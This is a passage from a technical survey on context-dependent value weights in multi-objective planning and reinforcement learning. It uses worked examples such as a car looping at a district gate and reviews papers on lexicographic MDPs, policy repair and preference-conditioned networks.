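The definition does not limit what counts as a context. If every decision were its own context, a designer could choose weights afterwards to fit almost anything a person did, but could not use those weights to predict the next decision. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the time of day as a feature and assigns different weights at 9:00 and 9:01. They advise designers to limit the number of contexts that trigger different value systems and to make the link between contexts and weights interpretable, for instance by using rules or clustering similar situations.

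The number of contexts grows quickly when conditions combine. Five yes-or-no conditions make 32 contexts, and each needs its own evidence. Boerstler and colleagues found with simulated people that models fitted to a few dozen answers differ from one another even if the underlying priorities never change.

The agent must also be able to observe the condition when it acts. It can look up population density on a map, but it can't tell whether the driver is in a hurry unless the driver says so. Planning is much harder when the context is hidden. Teoh and colleagues point out that the agent then has to infer the context from what it has seen so far and act on a belief about which one it is in.

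Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, add that a context should consist of exogenous features of the state, which normally means features the agent's actions do not control. Their example is a car that puts travel time first on a highway and pedestrian safety first in busy urban areas. In a construction zone, it puts avoiding uneven surfaces first, then pedestrian safety, then speed. A stretch of road can be both urban and under construction, so the designer also ranks the contexts and the higher-ranked one applies, which avoids the need for a separate rule for every combination.

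Not all of their examples fit this definition. In one simulation, an underwater robot is in the "coral" context only when it is near coral and carrying a chemical sample, and the robot decides when to pick the sample up. Even a car with a fixed map of contexts chooses which places to drive through, so it partly controls which weights apply.

Stating the condition as a rule lets the driver check it and object to it, but the rule will often be crude. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* warns that a general structure for contexts is very difficult to define, because decision scientists have struggled for decades to understand how factors influence decisions. A rule that applies from 5,000 residents per square kilometre treats a street with 4,990 differently from a neighbouring street with 5,010. Changing the weights gradually would remove the jump but would also bring back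 many slightly different value systems that nobody can check one by one.

### Local weighting

The formula $W(c)\cdot G(e)$ evaluates each option in one context, which is not enough for a trip that passes through several. The most direct extension weighs each step's reward by the context in which that step occurs. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the reward vector, a trajectory $\tau$ is worth

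$$U(\tau)=\sum_t W(c(s_t))\cdot\mathbf{r}_t$$

This is local weighting. For example, suppose a car at junction J can reach its destination through a dense district or by a bypass around it. The weights on efficiency and sustainability are (0.8, 0.2) outside the district and (0.2, 0.8) inside.

| Route from J | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District | -0.8 | -1.5 | 0.2, 0.8 | -1.36 |
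| Bypass | -1.5 | -0.9 | 0.8, 0.2 | -1.38 |

The car takes the route through the district, which beats the bypass by 0.02. This is odd, because the weights were supposed to protect the district and the bypass uses less fuel. The bypass loses because the weights make lost time count four times as much outside the district as inside it.

### Comparing weights across contexts

The driver's choices within the district show only that a unit of sustainability matters four times as much there as a unit of efficiency. Any pair of weights in a ratio of 1 to 4 expresses this equally well, so it is far from clear that the driver minds a minute on the bypass four times as much as a minute in the district. In the table, the outside weights stay at (0.8, 0.2), while the inside weights take four different pairs in that ratio.

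| How the designer sets the scale | Weights inside | District | Bypass | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair sums to 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | -1.36 | -1.38 | District |
| Inside weights 10% larger | 0.22, 0.88 | -1.50 | -1.38 | Bypass |
| Time matters equally everywhere | 0.8, 3.2 | -5.44 | -1.38 | Bypass |
| Fuel matters equally everywhere | 0.05, 0.2 | -0.34 | -1.38 | District |

All four agents would make the same choice between two routes that are both inside the district or both outside it. They disagree only at J, where the routes lie in different contexts. A driver who worries about the air residents breathe probably means something like the third row, in which time matters as much inside the district as outside and fuel matters more. Under the fourth row, burning a litre in the district is no worse than burning it elsewhere, but the driver is more patient there.

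Requiring the weights to sum to 1 is harmless when all the options share a context, the setting for which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proposed it, because multiplying that context's weights by a positive number never changes the options' ranking. But when a trip crosses contexts, the requirement sets by convention how much a minute in one context is worth compared with a minute in the other, even though that depends on the driver's values. Two values and two contexts make four weights. Multiplying all four by the same positive number changes nothing, so only three independent numbers matter. Making each context's pair sum to 1 leaves only two, because it removes the number that relates the weights in one context to those in the other.

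In Osman and d'Inverno's model, importances don't have to sum to 1. In one example, a community of single mothers gives an importance of 0.8 to keeping requests in proportion to offers of help and 0.7 to dividing the work evenly. This leaves room for converting importances between contexts but doesn't provide a way to do it, since 0.8 in one context may not mean the same as 0.8 in another.

Choices that cross the boundary can supply it. If the driver takes the bypass at J, the inside weights must be at least 1.5% larger than the ones that sum to 1. A designer could also look for a value that matters equally in every context and use it as a common unit. Time can be that unit if the driver is indifferent between losing five minutes inside the district and losing five minutes outside it. Adding up different people's utilities raises the same problem, but here one person can at least compare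 the two contexts.

Rescaling can have stranger effects when the weights differ between actions. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) study agents that are unsure which moral theory to follow and give each theory a credence, a weight for how much support it has. They argue that credences should depend on the context. For example, a firefighting robot with little time and computing power cannot predict distant consequences reliably, so it should give less credence to a theory that judges actions by their consequences. For each action separately, they adjust the credences and then rescale them to sum to 1, so lowering one theory's credence raises the others'.

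In their example, the robot can save only one of two rooms. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, rates the left room 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which normally follows rules and calculates consequences only when the rules fall short, rates them 4 and 3. Both theories prefer the left room. The credences are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, so the totals are

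$$0.6\times1+0.4\times4=2.2,\qquad 0.13\times0+0.87\times3=2.61$$

and the robot goes right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which holds that if every theory ranks one action above another, the overall ranking should too. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can violate it, including the standard one of maximising the credence-weighted average. They see this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups disappears or reverses when someone pools the groups. The University of California, Berkeley once admitted a larger share of men than of women overall, although four of its six largest departments admitted a larger share of women. The main reason was that more women applied to the departments that were harder to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation isn't necessarily a defect.

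In the robot's case, however, the right room wins only because of the rescaling. The right-room credences come from cutting 0.6 to 0.06 and then rescaling 0.06 and 0.4 to sum to 1. Without the rescaling, the right room would total 1.2 and lose. With the rescaling, the right room looks better because the robot trusts one theory less about that room. Credences resemble probabilities, so there is a reason to make them sum to 1, but weights on values don't need to.

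A similar reversal on the road is easier to defend. Suppose a second bypass scores (-0.9, -1.6), which is worse than the district on both values. Local weighting gives it -1.04, so it ranks above the district, which gets -1.36. If burning fuel among thousands of residents does more harm than burning it in open country, then the bypass is the right choice, and the mistake is treating fuel burned in the two places as equivalent.

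### What local weighting amounts to

Despite its changing weights, local weighting often needs no new mathematics. If the state reveals the context, as a car's position on a map does, the weighted reward depends only on the state and the action:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=W(c(s))\cdot\mathbf{r}(s,a)$$

The designer can compute this number in advance for every state and action. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with one reward, so the Bellman equation applies and the agent doesn't have to remember how much time or fuel it has used. If the context depends on something the state leaves out, such as whether schools are open, the designer can add it to the state. Teoh and colleagues merge their separate environments into one model in the same way when the context is observable. On a map of 100 junctions, adding the hour of the day to the state gives 2,400 states.

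Local weighting is also a fixed weighted sum of a longer list of values. Grouping the steps by context gives

$$\sum_t W(c(s_t))\cdot\mathbf{r}_t=\sum_c W(c)\cdot\!\!\sum_{t:\,c(s_t)=c}\!\!\mathbf{r}_t$$

The inner sum is the total the agent collects in context $c$. In the example from J, the list has four entries: efficiency outside, sustainability outside, efficiency inside and sustainability inside. The district route scores (0, 0, -0.8, -1.5) and the bypass scores (-1.5, -0.9, 0, 0). The weights are fixed at (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8). The apparent Pareto violation also disappears on this list, because the second bypass scores (-0.9, -1.6, 0, 0), which is better than the district route on two entries and worse on the other two.

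The longer list gives the agent more options than the original sum did. For example, contextual weights can make the home-care robot choose policy C, which helps only with the riskier tasks, by putting safety first in risky tasks and independence first in all others. No fixed weights could produce that choice. More generally, contextual weights can express a compromise that fixed weights cannot if the compromise follows an identifiable condition.

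### What it still cannot express

The longer list is still combined as a weighted sum, so it has all the restrictions of one. Each extra minute in the district must count as much as the one before, so the agent cannot follow a rule such as "no more than ten minutes a day in the district". The entries also can't interact. If a delivery van has to cross one of two equally dense neighbourhoods every day, local weighting gives the same score whether the van always crosses the same one or alternates between them. Favouring a shared burden requires a non-linear function of the two neighbourhoods' totals.

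A single reward also cannot represent some strict priorities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which an agent instead needs a list of utilities in strict order of priority. If preferences do not depend on the past, such an agent still has a best policy that depends only on the current state. Unlike non-linear functions of the totals, strict priorities therefore don't force an agent to keep track of its history.

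Rustagi and colleagues give each context a strict ordering instead of weights. The designer doesn't have to choose numbers, but comparing contexts becomes harder. If time comes first on the highway and pedestrian safety comes first in town, the orderings don't determine how much delay on the highway is justified to avoid the town, whereas with weights the designer could at least look for an exchange rate.

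### Non-linear functions as switching weights

Non-linear utility functions and contextual value systems are less separate than they seem. Under a non-linear function $u$, the worth of the next reward depends on the accrued reward $\mathbf{R}$. If $u$ is smooth and the next reward $\mathbf{r}$ is small, then

$$u(\mathbf{R}+\mathbf{r})-u(\mathbf{R})\approx\nabla u(\mathbf{R})\cdot\mathbf{r}$$

The gradient $\nabla u(\mathbf{R})$ lists how fast utility rises with each total, and these rates act as the weights. Nash welfare, for example, is the product of the totals. If the home-care robot has accrued 2 units of safety and 6 of independence, the weights are 6 on safety and 2 on independence, so a little more safety is worth three times as much as the same amount of independence. If it has accrued 6 units of safety and 2 of independence, the weights are reversed. With the minimum function, all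 the weight falls on whichever total is lower. With a threshold on safety, the weight on safety drops to zero once the robot reaches the threshold.

A non-linear function acts like a contextual value system whose context is the accrued reward. This approximation is inaccurate when steps are large. For instance, when the agent has accrued nothing, the gradient of the product is (0, 0) and gives no guidance. The agent then needs Kim and colleagues' exact method, which rewards each change in utility. The agent also has to plan for the weights it will have later, not just the ones it has now.

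When the weights come from a single utility function, the function also fixes their scale, and therefore the exchange rate between "contexts". But weights that a designer sets separately for different levels of accrued reward may not fit any utility function. Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5) until the first total reaches 1, and (0.25, 0.75) from then on. An agent that collects (1, 0) and then (0, 1) scores 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. If it collects the same rewards in the opposite order, it scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The totals are (1, 1) both times, so no function of the totals can give both scores. Some people may care about the order, but a designer could easily introduce this effect by accident.

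All this concerns expected scalarised return (ESR), which evaluates each run separately. Under scalarised expected return (SER), the weights don't switch during a run. If the agent can mix policies at random and $u$ is smooth, the best policy also maximises a weighted sum whose fixed weights are the gradient of $u$ at that policy's average totals. But the weights alone may not identify the best policy. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between policies A and B, its average totals are (5, 5), and the product's gradient there is also (5, 5). With these equal weights, A, B and the coin toss all score the same, so the weighted sum gives no reason to toss the coin instead of choosing A every day.

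Context can also matter in ways that no function of the original totals captures. For example, the same scores of (-0.8, -1.5) are worth -1.36 inside the dense district and -0.94 outside it. A designer who wants value to depend on both place and accrued reward can let the weights vary with both, but this makes the state larger and the rule harder to read.

### When contexts reduce to orderings of values

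A contextual value system assumes that the same values, with the same meanings, can account for a person's judgements in every context. In *From Contexts to Values*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested a version of this assumption in argumentation theory, which models reasoning as a set of arguments that attack one another. In a value-based framework, each argument promotes one value, and an audience ranks the values. An attack fails only if the argument under attack promotes a strictly higher-ranked value.

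Sadowski and Chudziak start from a table of which arguments defeat which others in each context. For example, a safety argument might defeat a cost argument during an incident but not during routine planning. They ask whether they can reproduce the whole table by giving each argument a fixed value, such as safety or cost, and ranking the values separately for each context. This works for the example if safety ranks above cost during incidents and below it during routine planning.

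The worked example includes two contexts that no single assignment of values to arguments can fit. Argument x attacks y, y attacks z, and z attacks x. In context 1, all three attacks succeed, so no argument's value ranks below that of the argument it attacks. Because the attacks form a cycle, all three arguments must promote the same value. In context 2, the attack on y fails, so y must promote a higher value than x. Each context can be represented alone, the first by giving all three arguments the same value and the second by ranking y's value above z's and z's above x's.

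The general test checks whether the arguments can be sorted into groups that share a value. Within a group, every attack must succeed in every context. Between two groups, all attacks in the same direction must have the same outcome in a given context, and attacks in opposite directions must have opposite outcomes. The preferences implied by these outcomes must not form a cycle in any context. The algorithm starts with each argument in its own group and merges only groups that must share a value. If an attack within a merged group fails in some context, no assignment of values exists. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the program gave the same answer as exhaustive search on all 547,795 cases with three arguments and up to three contexts.

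Sadowski and Chudziak then measured how often randomly generated tables pass the test. They checked every case for three arguments and up to three contexts, and sampled 200,000 cases for each of the other entries.

| Arguments | 1 context | 2 contexts | 3 contexts | 4 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54.9% | 10.5% | 1.51% | 0.18% |
| 4 | 20.3% | 0.52% | 0.009% | below 0.002% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 0.003% | below 0.002% | below 0.002% |

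These percentages do not show how often people's priorities would pass. Sadowski and Chudziak call their random tables a null model, not a model of applications, and a table written with values in mind should pass far more often. The sampling method also raises the probability of any given attack from 2/3 with one context to 16/17 with four, so part of the decline from left to right comes from denser networks of attacks. The test is also strict, because the rankings must reproduce every attack. Rankings that get some attacks wrong might still lead to the same accepted arguments, but Sadowski and Chudziak have no comparably fast way to check for this.

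Weighted value systems differ more basically from this model, in which an argument promotes exactly one value and an attack either succeeds or fails. In a weighted system, a route has a score on every value, and a small advantage on one value can outweigh an advantage on another. If the grounding is known and each choice stays within one context, the designer can also fit the weights for each context separately, so a system that can represent each context alone can represent them all together. The conflict between x, y and z arises because the assignment of values is unknown and has to serve both contexts. A designer who infers both the grounding and the weights from people's choices faces the same constraint. The choices may fit a weighted sum in each context separately even if no shared grounding fits them all.

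## Planning when priorities change along the way

Local weighting needs weights that are comparable across contexts, but a designer may have only a separate set of weights for each context. Current-context evaluation is a simpler rule that needs only these separate sets. Whenever the agent has to decide, it uses the weights for its current context to evaluate its whole future.

The problem of scale disappears because the agent compares all its options using the same weights. But the agent may change its plan whenever the context changes, and on a road network that can stop it from ever reaching its destination.

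### The car at the gate

Junction J from the earlier example lies outside the dense district. The route through the district scores (-0.8, -1.5) on efficiency and sustainability, and the bypass scores (-1.5, -0.9). Suppose a gate, G, lies just inside the district, and driving between J and G in either direction changes neither score. The car considers only plans that end at its destination.

| Position | Weights | District | Bypass | Choice |
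|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, outside | 0.8, 0.2 | -0.94 | -1.38 | District |
| G, inside | 0.2, 0.8 | -1.36 | -1.02 | Bypass |

At J, the car enters the district to save time. At G, fuel matters more, so the car turns round to take the bypass. Back at J, it repeats the first calculation and enters again. It goes back and forth for ever, although its map is perfect and each decision is the best one under its current weights.

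Penalizing the moves doesn't necessarily stop the loop. Suppose each move between J and G adds a penalty of $c$ on both values. The car still prefers the district at J if $c$ is below 0.44, and still turns back at G if $c$ is below 0.34. A penalty of 0.34 is more than 40% of the time the whole district route takes. With any penalty below that, the loop continues and the losses grow without limit. Past losses don't deter the car because it considers only future losses, which look the same on every round.

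Current-context evaluation works when the context lasts. If a driver says before setting off that she is in a hurry today, the weights for a hurry apply to the whole trip. At J, the car's map shows that the current weights will stop applying at the gate. The car uses them anyway to judge the drive through the district, and it also assumes that it will still be acting on them there. Correcting either error breaks the loop.

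### Plans that people abandon

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, found a similar problem in how people plan their spending. He considered a consumer who divides a fixed stock of goods over time, picks the best plan today and reconsiders it later. If the weight the consumer gives a future date depends on how far away it is, the consumer will generally abandon the plan, even if nothing unexpected happens.

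Suppose a woman gives today a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of 0.5. On Friday, she weights Saturday and Sunday equally, so she plans to spend the same amount on each. When Saturday comes, it counts twice as much as Sunday, and she spends more than she planned. Only discounting at a constant rate avoids this change, with each day counting for, say, 90% as much as the day before. The ratio between Saturday and Sunday is then the same on Friday as on Saturday, so she keeps to her plan.

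Strotz also pointed out that a weight can depend on the date itself. He might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and the weight on that day does not change as it approaches. Local weighting is similar, because a litre of fuel burned in the district has the same weight wherever the car is when it plans. Under current-context evaluation, the weight on that litre changes when the car passes the gate.

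The car is worse off than the woman in one respect, because it can return to J and face the same choice again. She can't go back to Friday, so her weekend ends however often she revises her plan.

If the car pays for each move, it falls into a Dutch book, a series of choices that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* argues that people are less vulnerable to this if their preferences are "effectively consistent", meaning that their tastes change but they never revise their plans. The car would be consistent in this sense if one route were better on both values, since it would then choose that route at both J and G.

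### Ways out of the loop

The car could commit itself at J and ignore what it calculates at G. Strotz called this precommitment, and mentioned that he took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though he lost interest by doing so. Committing gets the car to its destination through the district. But if the trip had started at G, the car would have committed to the bypass, so the route depends on where the car makes its plan. A car that commits at J also applies the open-country weights throughout the district, where they were never meant to apply, and it can't respond to new information. Strotz thought uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the main reason people don't commit themselves more often.

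His alternative was consistent planning, in which a person predicts their later choices and picks the best plan among those they will actually carry out. A consumer with a final date can work backwards from it. The car can always return to J, so it has no final date to work backwards from.

Assume a small penalty for each move. A car that foresees its own later choices avoids the loop, but it still has two stable plans, one for each route. In the first, the car expects to re-enter the district whenever it returns to J. Turning round at G would therefore gain nothing, so it drives on, which makes entering the better choice at J. In the second, the car always takes the bypass from J. Turning round at G is then worthwhile, so entering the district from J would be a waste.

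Local weighting scores the district at -1.36 and the bypass at -1.38 from both J and G, so the car enters the district and keeps going. If the designer made the district's weights 10% larger, the car would take the bypass from J and would also turn back if it started at G. With either set of weights, the car never reverses a decision. Local weighting is the better remedy for contexts that depend on where a harm occurs, provided the designer can find the exchange rate between contexts. Strict priorities have no such rate, and the main planning methods for them rely on a form of foresight.

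### Orderings that depend on the state

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) divides the states of a decision problem into parts and gives each part its own lexicographic ordering of objectives. Its example is a car that can drive itself on main roads but not on side streets. An attentive driver wants above all to arrive quickly, while a tired one wants to avoid driving by hand. The state therefore includes whether the driver is tired, which determines the order of the two objectives.

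A strict ordering would reject a much more restful route to save one second. Wray and colleagues therefore allow slack, an amount by which the agent may fall short on a higher objective in order to do better on a lower one. They gave the attentive driver 10 seconds. The agent has to spread this over the trip, because small losses at each step add up. If it discounts later steps by a factor $\gamma$, a loss of $\eta$ at every step adds up to

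$$\eta+\gamma\eta+\gamma^2\eta+\dots=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

To keep the total within a slack of $\delta$, the agent may give up at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$ at each step. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a total slack of 10 seconds, it may give up at most 1 second per step.

Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, works on one part of the state space at a time, keeping the values in the other parts fixed. For each state in that part, it finds the best achievable value of the top objective and discards any action that falls short by more than the slack. It then repeats this for the next objective, using only the remaining actions. It cycles through the parts until the values stop changing.

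Each part of the plan takes the others into account, because the values of states in other parts come from the actions the agent will take there. Wray and colleagues prove that the result is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each part is a player that controls the actions in its own states. Changing the plan in only one part can't improve the outcome, judged by that part's own ordering, by more than the permitted slack. The two stable plans at J and G are both equilibria, so we can't choose between them on that basis alone.

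An agent can foresee its later actions and still judge them by its current priorities. In the driving model, an attentive driver has a 10% chance of becoming tired at each transition. The plan for an attentive driver allows for this, but it still puts time first for the whole trip. Under this plan, the driver won't take a road that is slower by more than the slack just to avoid an hour of driving while tired, even though a tired driver will care most about avoiding that hour.

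The proof that the algorithm settles assumes that the part with the largest remaining error settles first and then stays fixed. This is plausible for the tired driver, because the model describes drivers becoming tired but not recovering, so the algorithm can solve the tired part without knowing the attentive one. There is no obvious reason for the assumption to hold at J and G, where each decision depends on the other.

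The problem doesn't arise when one ordering applies in every state and preferences ignore the past, because in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* the same policy is then best from every starting state. When the ordering changes between J and G, no policy can be best from both, because the best plan from J goes through the district and the best plan from G avoids it.

Wray and colleagues tested the method on road maps of parts of ten American cities. Just north of Boston Common, it planned a direct route for an attentive driver and a longer but largely self-driven route for a tired one. On an ordinary processor, planning took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as with a weighted sum. For the New York map, which had 3,608 states, planning took about four and a half hours on an ordinary processor and under nine minutes on a graphics processor.

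They also construct a small problem in which no fixed weights produce the lexicographic policy, because one pair of states requires a weight of exactly 1/3 on the first objective and another pair requires exactly 2/3.

### Merging and repairing policies

Rustagi and colleagues address loops directly. Their algorithm starts from the strict ordering for each context and the ranking of contexts described earlier. Each context can also have its own reward functions. There are four steps:

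1. For each context, it computes a policy for the whole map as if that context applied everywhere.
2. It merges these policies by taking, in each state, the action from the policy for that state's context.
3. It checks whether the merged policy can reach the goal from every state. To do this, it gives the goal a reward of 1 and everything else 0, then works out each state's value under the merged policy. A value of 0 means that the agent can never reach the goal from that state. Rustagi and colleagues call this a conflict.
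4. If it finds a conflict, it identifies the lowest-ranked context involved. It keeps the actions in all higher-ranked contexts and plans again for this context and any below it, from the highest of them down. It then repeats the check. If a conflict remains, it includes the next context up and tries again.

The first two steps amount to current-context evaluation, with orderings in place of weights. Suppose time comes first at J, in open country, and fuel comes first at G, in the district. Under the merged policy, the car enters the district at J and turns back at G, so both states have a value of 0. If the district ranks above open country, the algorithm keeps the action at G and plans again at J. Entering would lead straight back to J, so the car takes the bypass. If open country ranks higher, the algorithm keeps the decision to enter and changes the action at G, so the car drives through.

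The ranking picks one of the two stable plans that foresight left open. A designer might want a different ranking for this choice than for deciding which context applies where several overlap. For example, a construction zone could reasonably take precedence on an urban street that is being dug up, without its plan taking precedence over the plans for the rest of the city.

### Results with known contexts

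Rustagi and colleagues tested the algorithm in three simulated domains, each with three objectives and three contexts. An underwater robot had to deliver a chemical sample, avoid damaging coral and save battery power by avoiding eddies. A taxi had to drop passengers off quickly, stay on roads where it could drive itself and avoid potholes. A warehouse robot had to deliver packages quickly, avoid slippery tiles and keep out of narrow corridors where people worked.

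They ran 100 trials on five versions of each domain. They compared their method with the merged policy before repair, an adaptation of Wray and colleagues' method that planned for the contexts in order of rank, and a neural network that takes the current weights as an input (Yang et al., 2019). Each cell below gives the percentage of conflicts, followed by the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

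| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts in order of rank | 40.4 / 39.2 | 34.2 / 28.3 | 13.1 / 88.7 |
| Network with weights as input | 28.7 / 62.4 | 11.2 / 94.1 | 4.2 / 98.6 |
| Merged policy, no repair | 19.8 / 88.4 | 34.2 / 83 | 6.7 / 95.2 |
| Merged policy, with repair | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

Loops are common when the designer simply merges separate policies, and the repair removed all of them. These results are for known contexts. When the algorithm had to infer each state's context from demonstrations, some runs failed to reach the goal.

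The algorithm repeats the repair until the check finds no conflicts or there are no more contexts to include, so the count of zero conflicts is weaker evidence than the perfect arrival rate. A policy passes the check if it has any chance of reaching the goal from each state, but here the policy reached the goal every time.

They also tried the warehouse task on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to collect and deliver an object indoors. Without repair, the robot never reached its goal. With repair, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on avoiding slippery tiles and 0.93 on avoiding narrow corridors. The adapted method scored 0.72 and 0.94, and the network 0.43 and 0.83. These are averages over only five trials, but they show that the loops also occur outside the simulator.

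### What the guarantee leaves out

Rustagi and colleagues prove that the repair always finds a conflict-free policy, assuming one exists under the ranking of contexts. This assumption matters because the repair can never change the actions in the top-ranked context, since it always plans for that context as if it applied everywhere.

Suppose the only road to the destination crosses the district, the district has the highest rank, and its first objective is to burn as little fuel as possible. A car at the gate could drive through, but under that ordering it does best to stay parked forever, and no change of plan outside the district can get it through. After trying every context, the algorithm would return a policy that still contains the conflict. If we say that no conflict-free policy exists "under the ranking" in this case, the proof doesn't apply, but then the designer may not know whether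 the guarantee holds until the algorithm has run.

The proof has a gap. It relies on the claim that changing the actions in lower-ranked contexts cannot create conflicts in higher-ranked ones, because the actions there stay the same. But whether an agent can reach the goal from a state depends on what it does in all the states along the way. For example, a car that turns back at G arrives if it always takes the bypass from J. If a later change at J sends it into the district instead, turning back at G becomes part of a loop. The final check would detect this conflict but not resolve it.

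The definition of a conflict is also narrow. Suppose that each time the car is at J, there is a 1% chance that traffic blocks the gate and the car takes the bypass. The goal is now reachable, so the check finds no conflict, yet the car will visit J 100 times on average before it takes the bypass. The check would also pass a policy that takes a very long detour. A designer who cares about wasted effort would also have to limit the expected number of steps.

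To measure how well each method balanced the objectives, Rustagi and colleagues scored it by its worst result on any objective, as a share of the maximum possible. With known contexts, their method had the highest score in all three domains. But a lexicographic ordering doesn't require balance. Suppose safety comes first, and one policy scores (0.95, 0.3, 0.8) on safety and two other objectives while another scores 0.7 on all three. The ordering ranks the first policy higher because it is safer, even though its worst result is lower.

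Totals for a whole run also don't show in which contexts the agent scored well. A taxi could have a good overall comfort score because it drove gently on smooth roads, where comfort was not the priority, even if it raced over potholes, where comfort was the priority. A closer test would measure how much of the top objective the agent gave up in each context and whether the repair required that loss.

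The ranking is a value judgement too. In the warehouse, the zone with slippery tiles ranks above normal operation, which ranks above the corridors with people in them. So when plans conflict, the plan that puts the workers' convenience first is the one that changes. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that such priorities often rest on experts' subjective judgement and have ethical implications.

### Networks that take the weights as input

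Planning methods need a model of the problem, and the number of states limits them. Learning agents can avoid both difficulties by giving a neural network the weights along with the state, so that one network covers every set of weights. An early version for large problems came from Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, their network estimates a vector $\mathbf{Q}$ of future totals, one for each objective. It learns by moving its estimate towards a target:

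$$\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}}=\mathbf{r}+\gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*;\mathbf{w}),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}\;\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a';\mathbf{w})$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the reward vector from the present step, $s'$ is the next state and $a^*$ is the action the agent expects to take there. Because the same weights $\mathbf{w}$ appear throughout, the network learns to predict future rewards assuming the weights never change again, and the agent judges those rewards by its present weights. This is current-context evaluation, including the assumption that the agent will keep acting on those weights.

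The assumption suited Minecart, the test environment Abels and colleagues used, in which a cart collects two ores, sells them at its base and pays for fuel. The weights are prices, which change over time but do not depend on where the cart is. A network that has adapted to new prices tends to forget what to do under old ones, so they trained it on each stored experience twice, once with the current weights and once with a random earlier set. They also stored whole runs with widely varying totals to preserve data relevant to unusual prices. The network adapted quickly to rare, abrupt changes and learned good policies when prices changed regularly.

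On the road between J and G, the same training would make the car loop. Given the outside weights at J, the network would learn that entering the district is worth -0.94, because its target is calculated as if the car will drive straight through. Given the inside weights at G, it would learn that turning back is worth -1.02. More training would make both estimates more accurate, and the car would loop more reliably. This may partly explain why the network in the tests by Rustagi and colleagues produced conflicts in all three domains, though imperfect learning could also cause them.

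More recent work mostly keeps the same definition. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the value of an action as the expected return from then on, all weighted by the current weights. The paper is about a different fault, which affects some methods that reuse old data by replacing the weights the agent was given with the trade-off it actually achieved. If a simulated hopping robot falls over within a few dozen steps, these methods replace every set of weights in the episode with the same narrow trade-off, and the agent trains on little else.

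*PCHC* (2026) also uses a single network, to control a humanoid robot, but it keeps the rewards for the basic task separate from the objectives that the user can weight. The robot therefore keeps its incentive to do the task whatever weights the user chooses. A car's reward for reaching its destination could be kept separate in the same way. This would discourage endless loops but wouldn't determine which route the car takes.

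A network can also ignore the preference weights it is given. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues show that the usual performance measures can miss this. One of them, expected utility, scores each set of weights by the best result among everything the agent can do. Suppose a car has a fast style and a gentle one, but drives gently when the weights favour speed and fast when they favour comfort. It scores as well as a car that responds correctly, because a suitable style exists for each set of weights. The researchers propose using a rank correlation to check whether more weight on an objective leads to a higher score on it. The correlation is 1 if it always does, about 0 if the agent ignores the weights, and -1 if more weight always leads to a lower score.

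de las Heras Molins and colleagues also note that a user can change the weights during an episode without retraining the network. The network will accept the new weights, but designers typically train it with one set per episode, so it has no experience of changes partway through. Their measure compares whole episodes with fixed weights, so a car could pass it perfectly and still loop at the gate.

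### Agents that choose their own weights

In some systems from 2026, the agent itself sets the weights on its objectives as it acts. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent in a team a controller that generates new weights at every step from what the agent observes locally. The agent's policy takes these weights as input. Training also uses them to combine the agent's credit on each objective into a single number. The current weights therefore determine whether an action counts as good, and this rule does not ensure that those judgements agree from one step to the next.

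In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) handle the switching more carefully. Their four-legged robot carries a stack of loose boxes on a flat board over slopes and steps. The boxes may slide off if the robot moves fast, but it may not get over the terrain if it is too cautious. They first trained a policy that takes one weight for movement and another for the stability of the load, keeping both fixed throughout each episode. They then froze this policy and trained a second network to adjust the weights based only on the robot's sense of its own motion and posture.

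To prevent unstable switching, the second network changes the weights less often than the robot chooses its movements. Its training also penalizes abrupt changes, more heavily when the robot is steady and less heavily when its posture or instructions change quickly.

Such a delay could also free the car at the gate. Suppose the cost of the district route is spread evenly along it. Under the inside weights, finishing the route from a fraction $x$ of the way along costs $1.36(1-x)$, while going back and taking the bypass costs $1.36x+1.02$. Going back is cheaper only if $x$ is below 0.125, so if the car kept its outside weights for the first eighth of the district route, it would carry on to the end. But the delay works as a short commitment to the plan made at J, and it has the same drawback.

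The more important safeguard is how Namura and colleagues trained the second network. They used a fixed reward to score each choice of weights by how well the robot followed the commanded speed and kept the boxes in place over the rest of the episode. The weights are therefore a means of controlling the robot and don't change what counts as success. Because the weights change during these episodes, the network can also learn the consequences of its own later switches.

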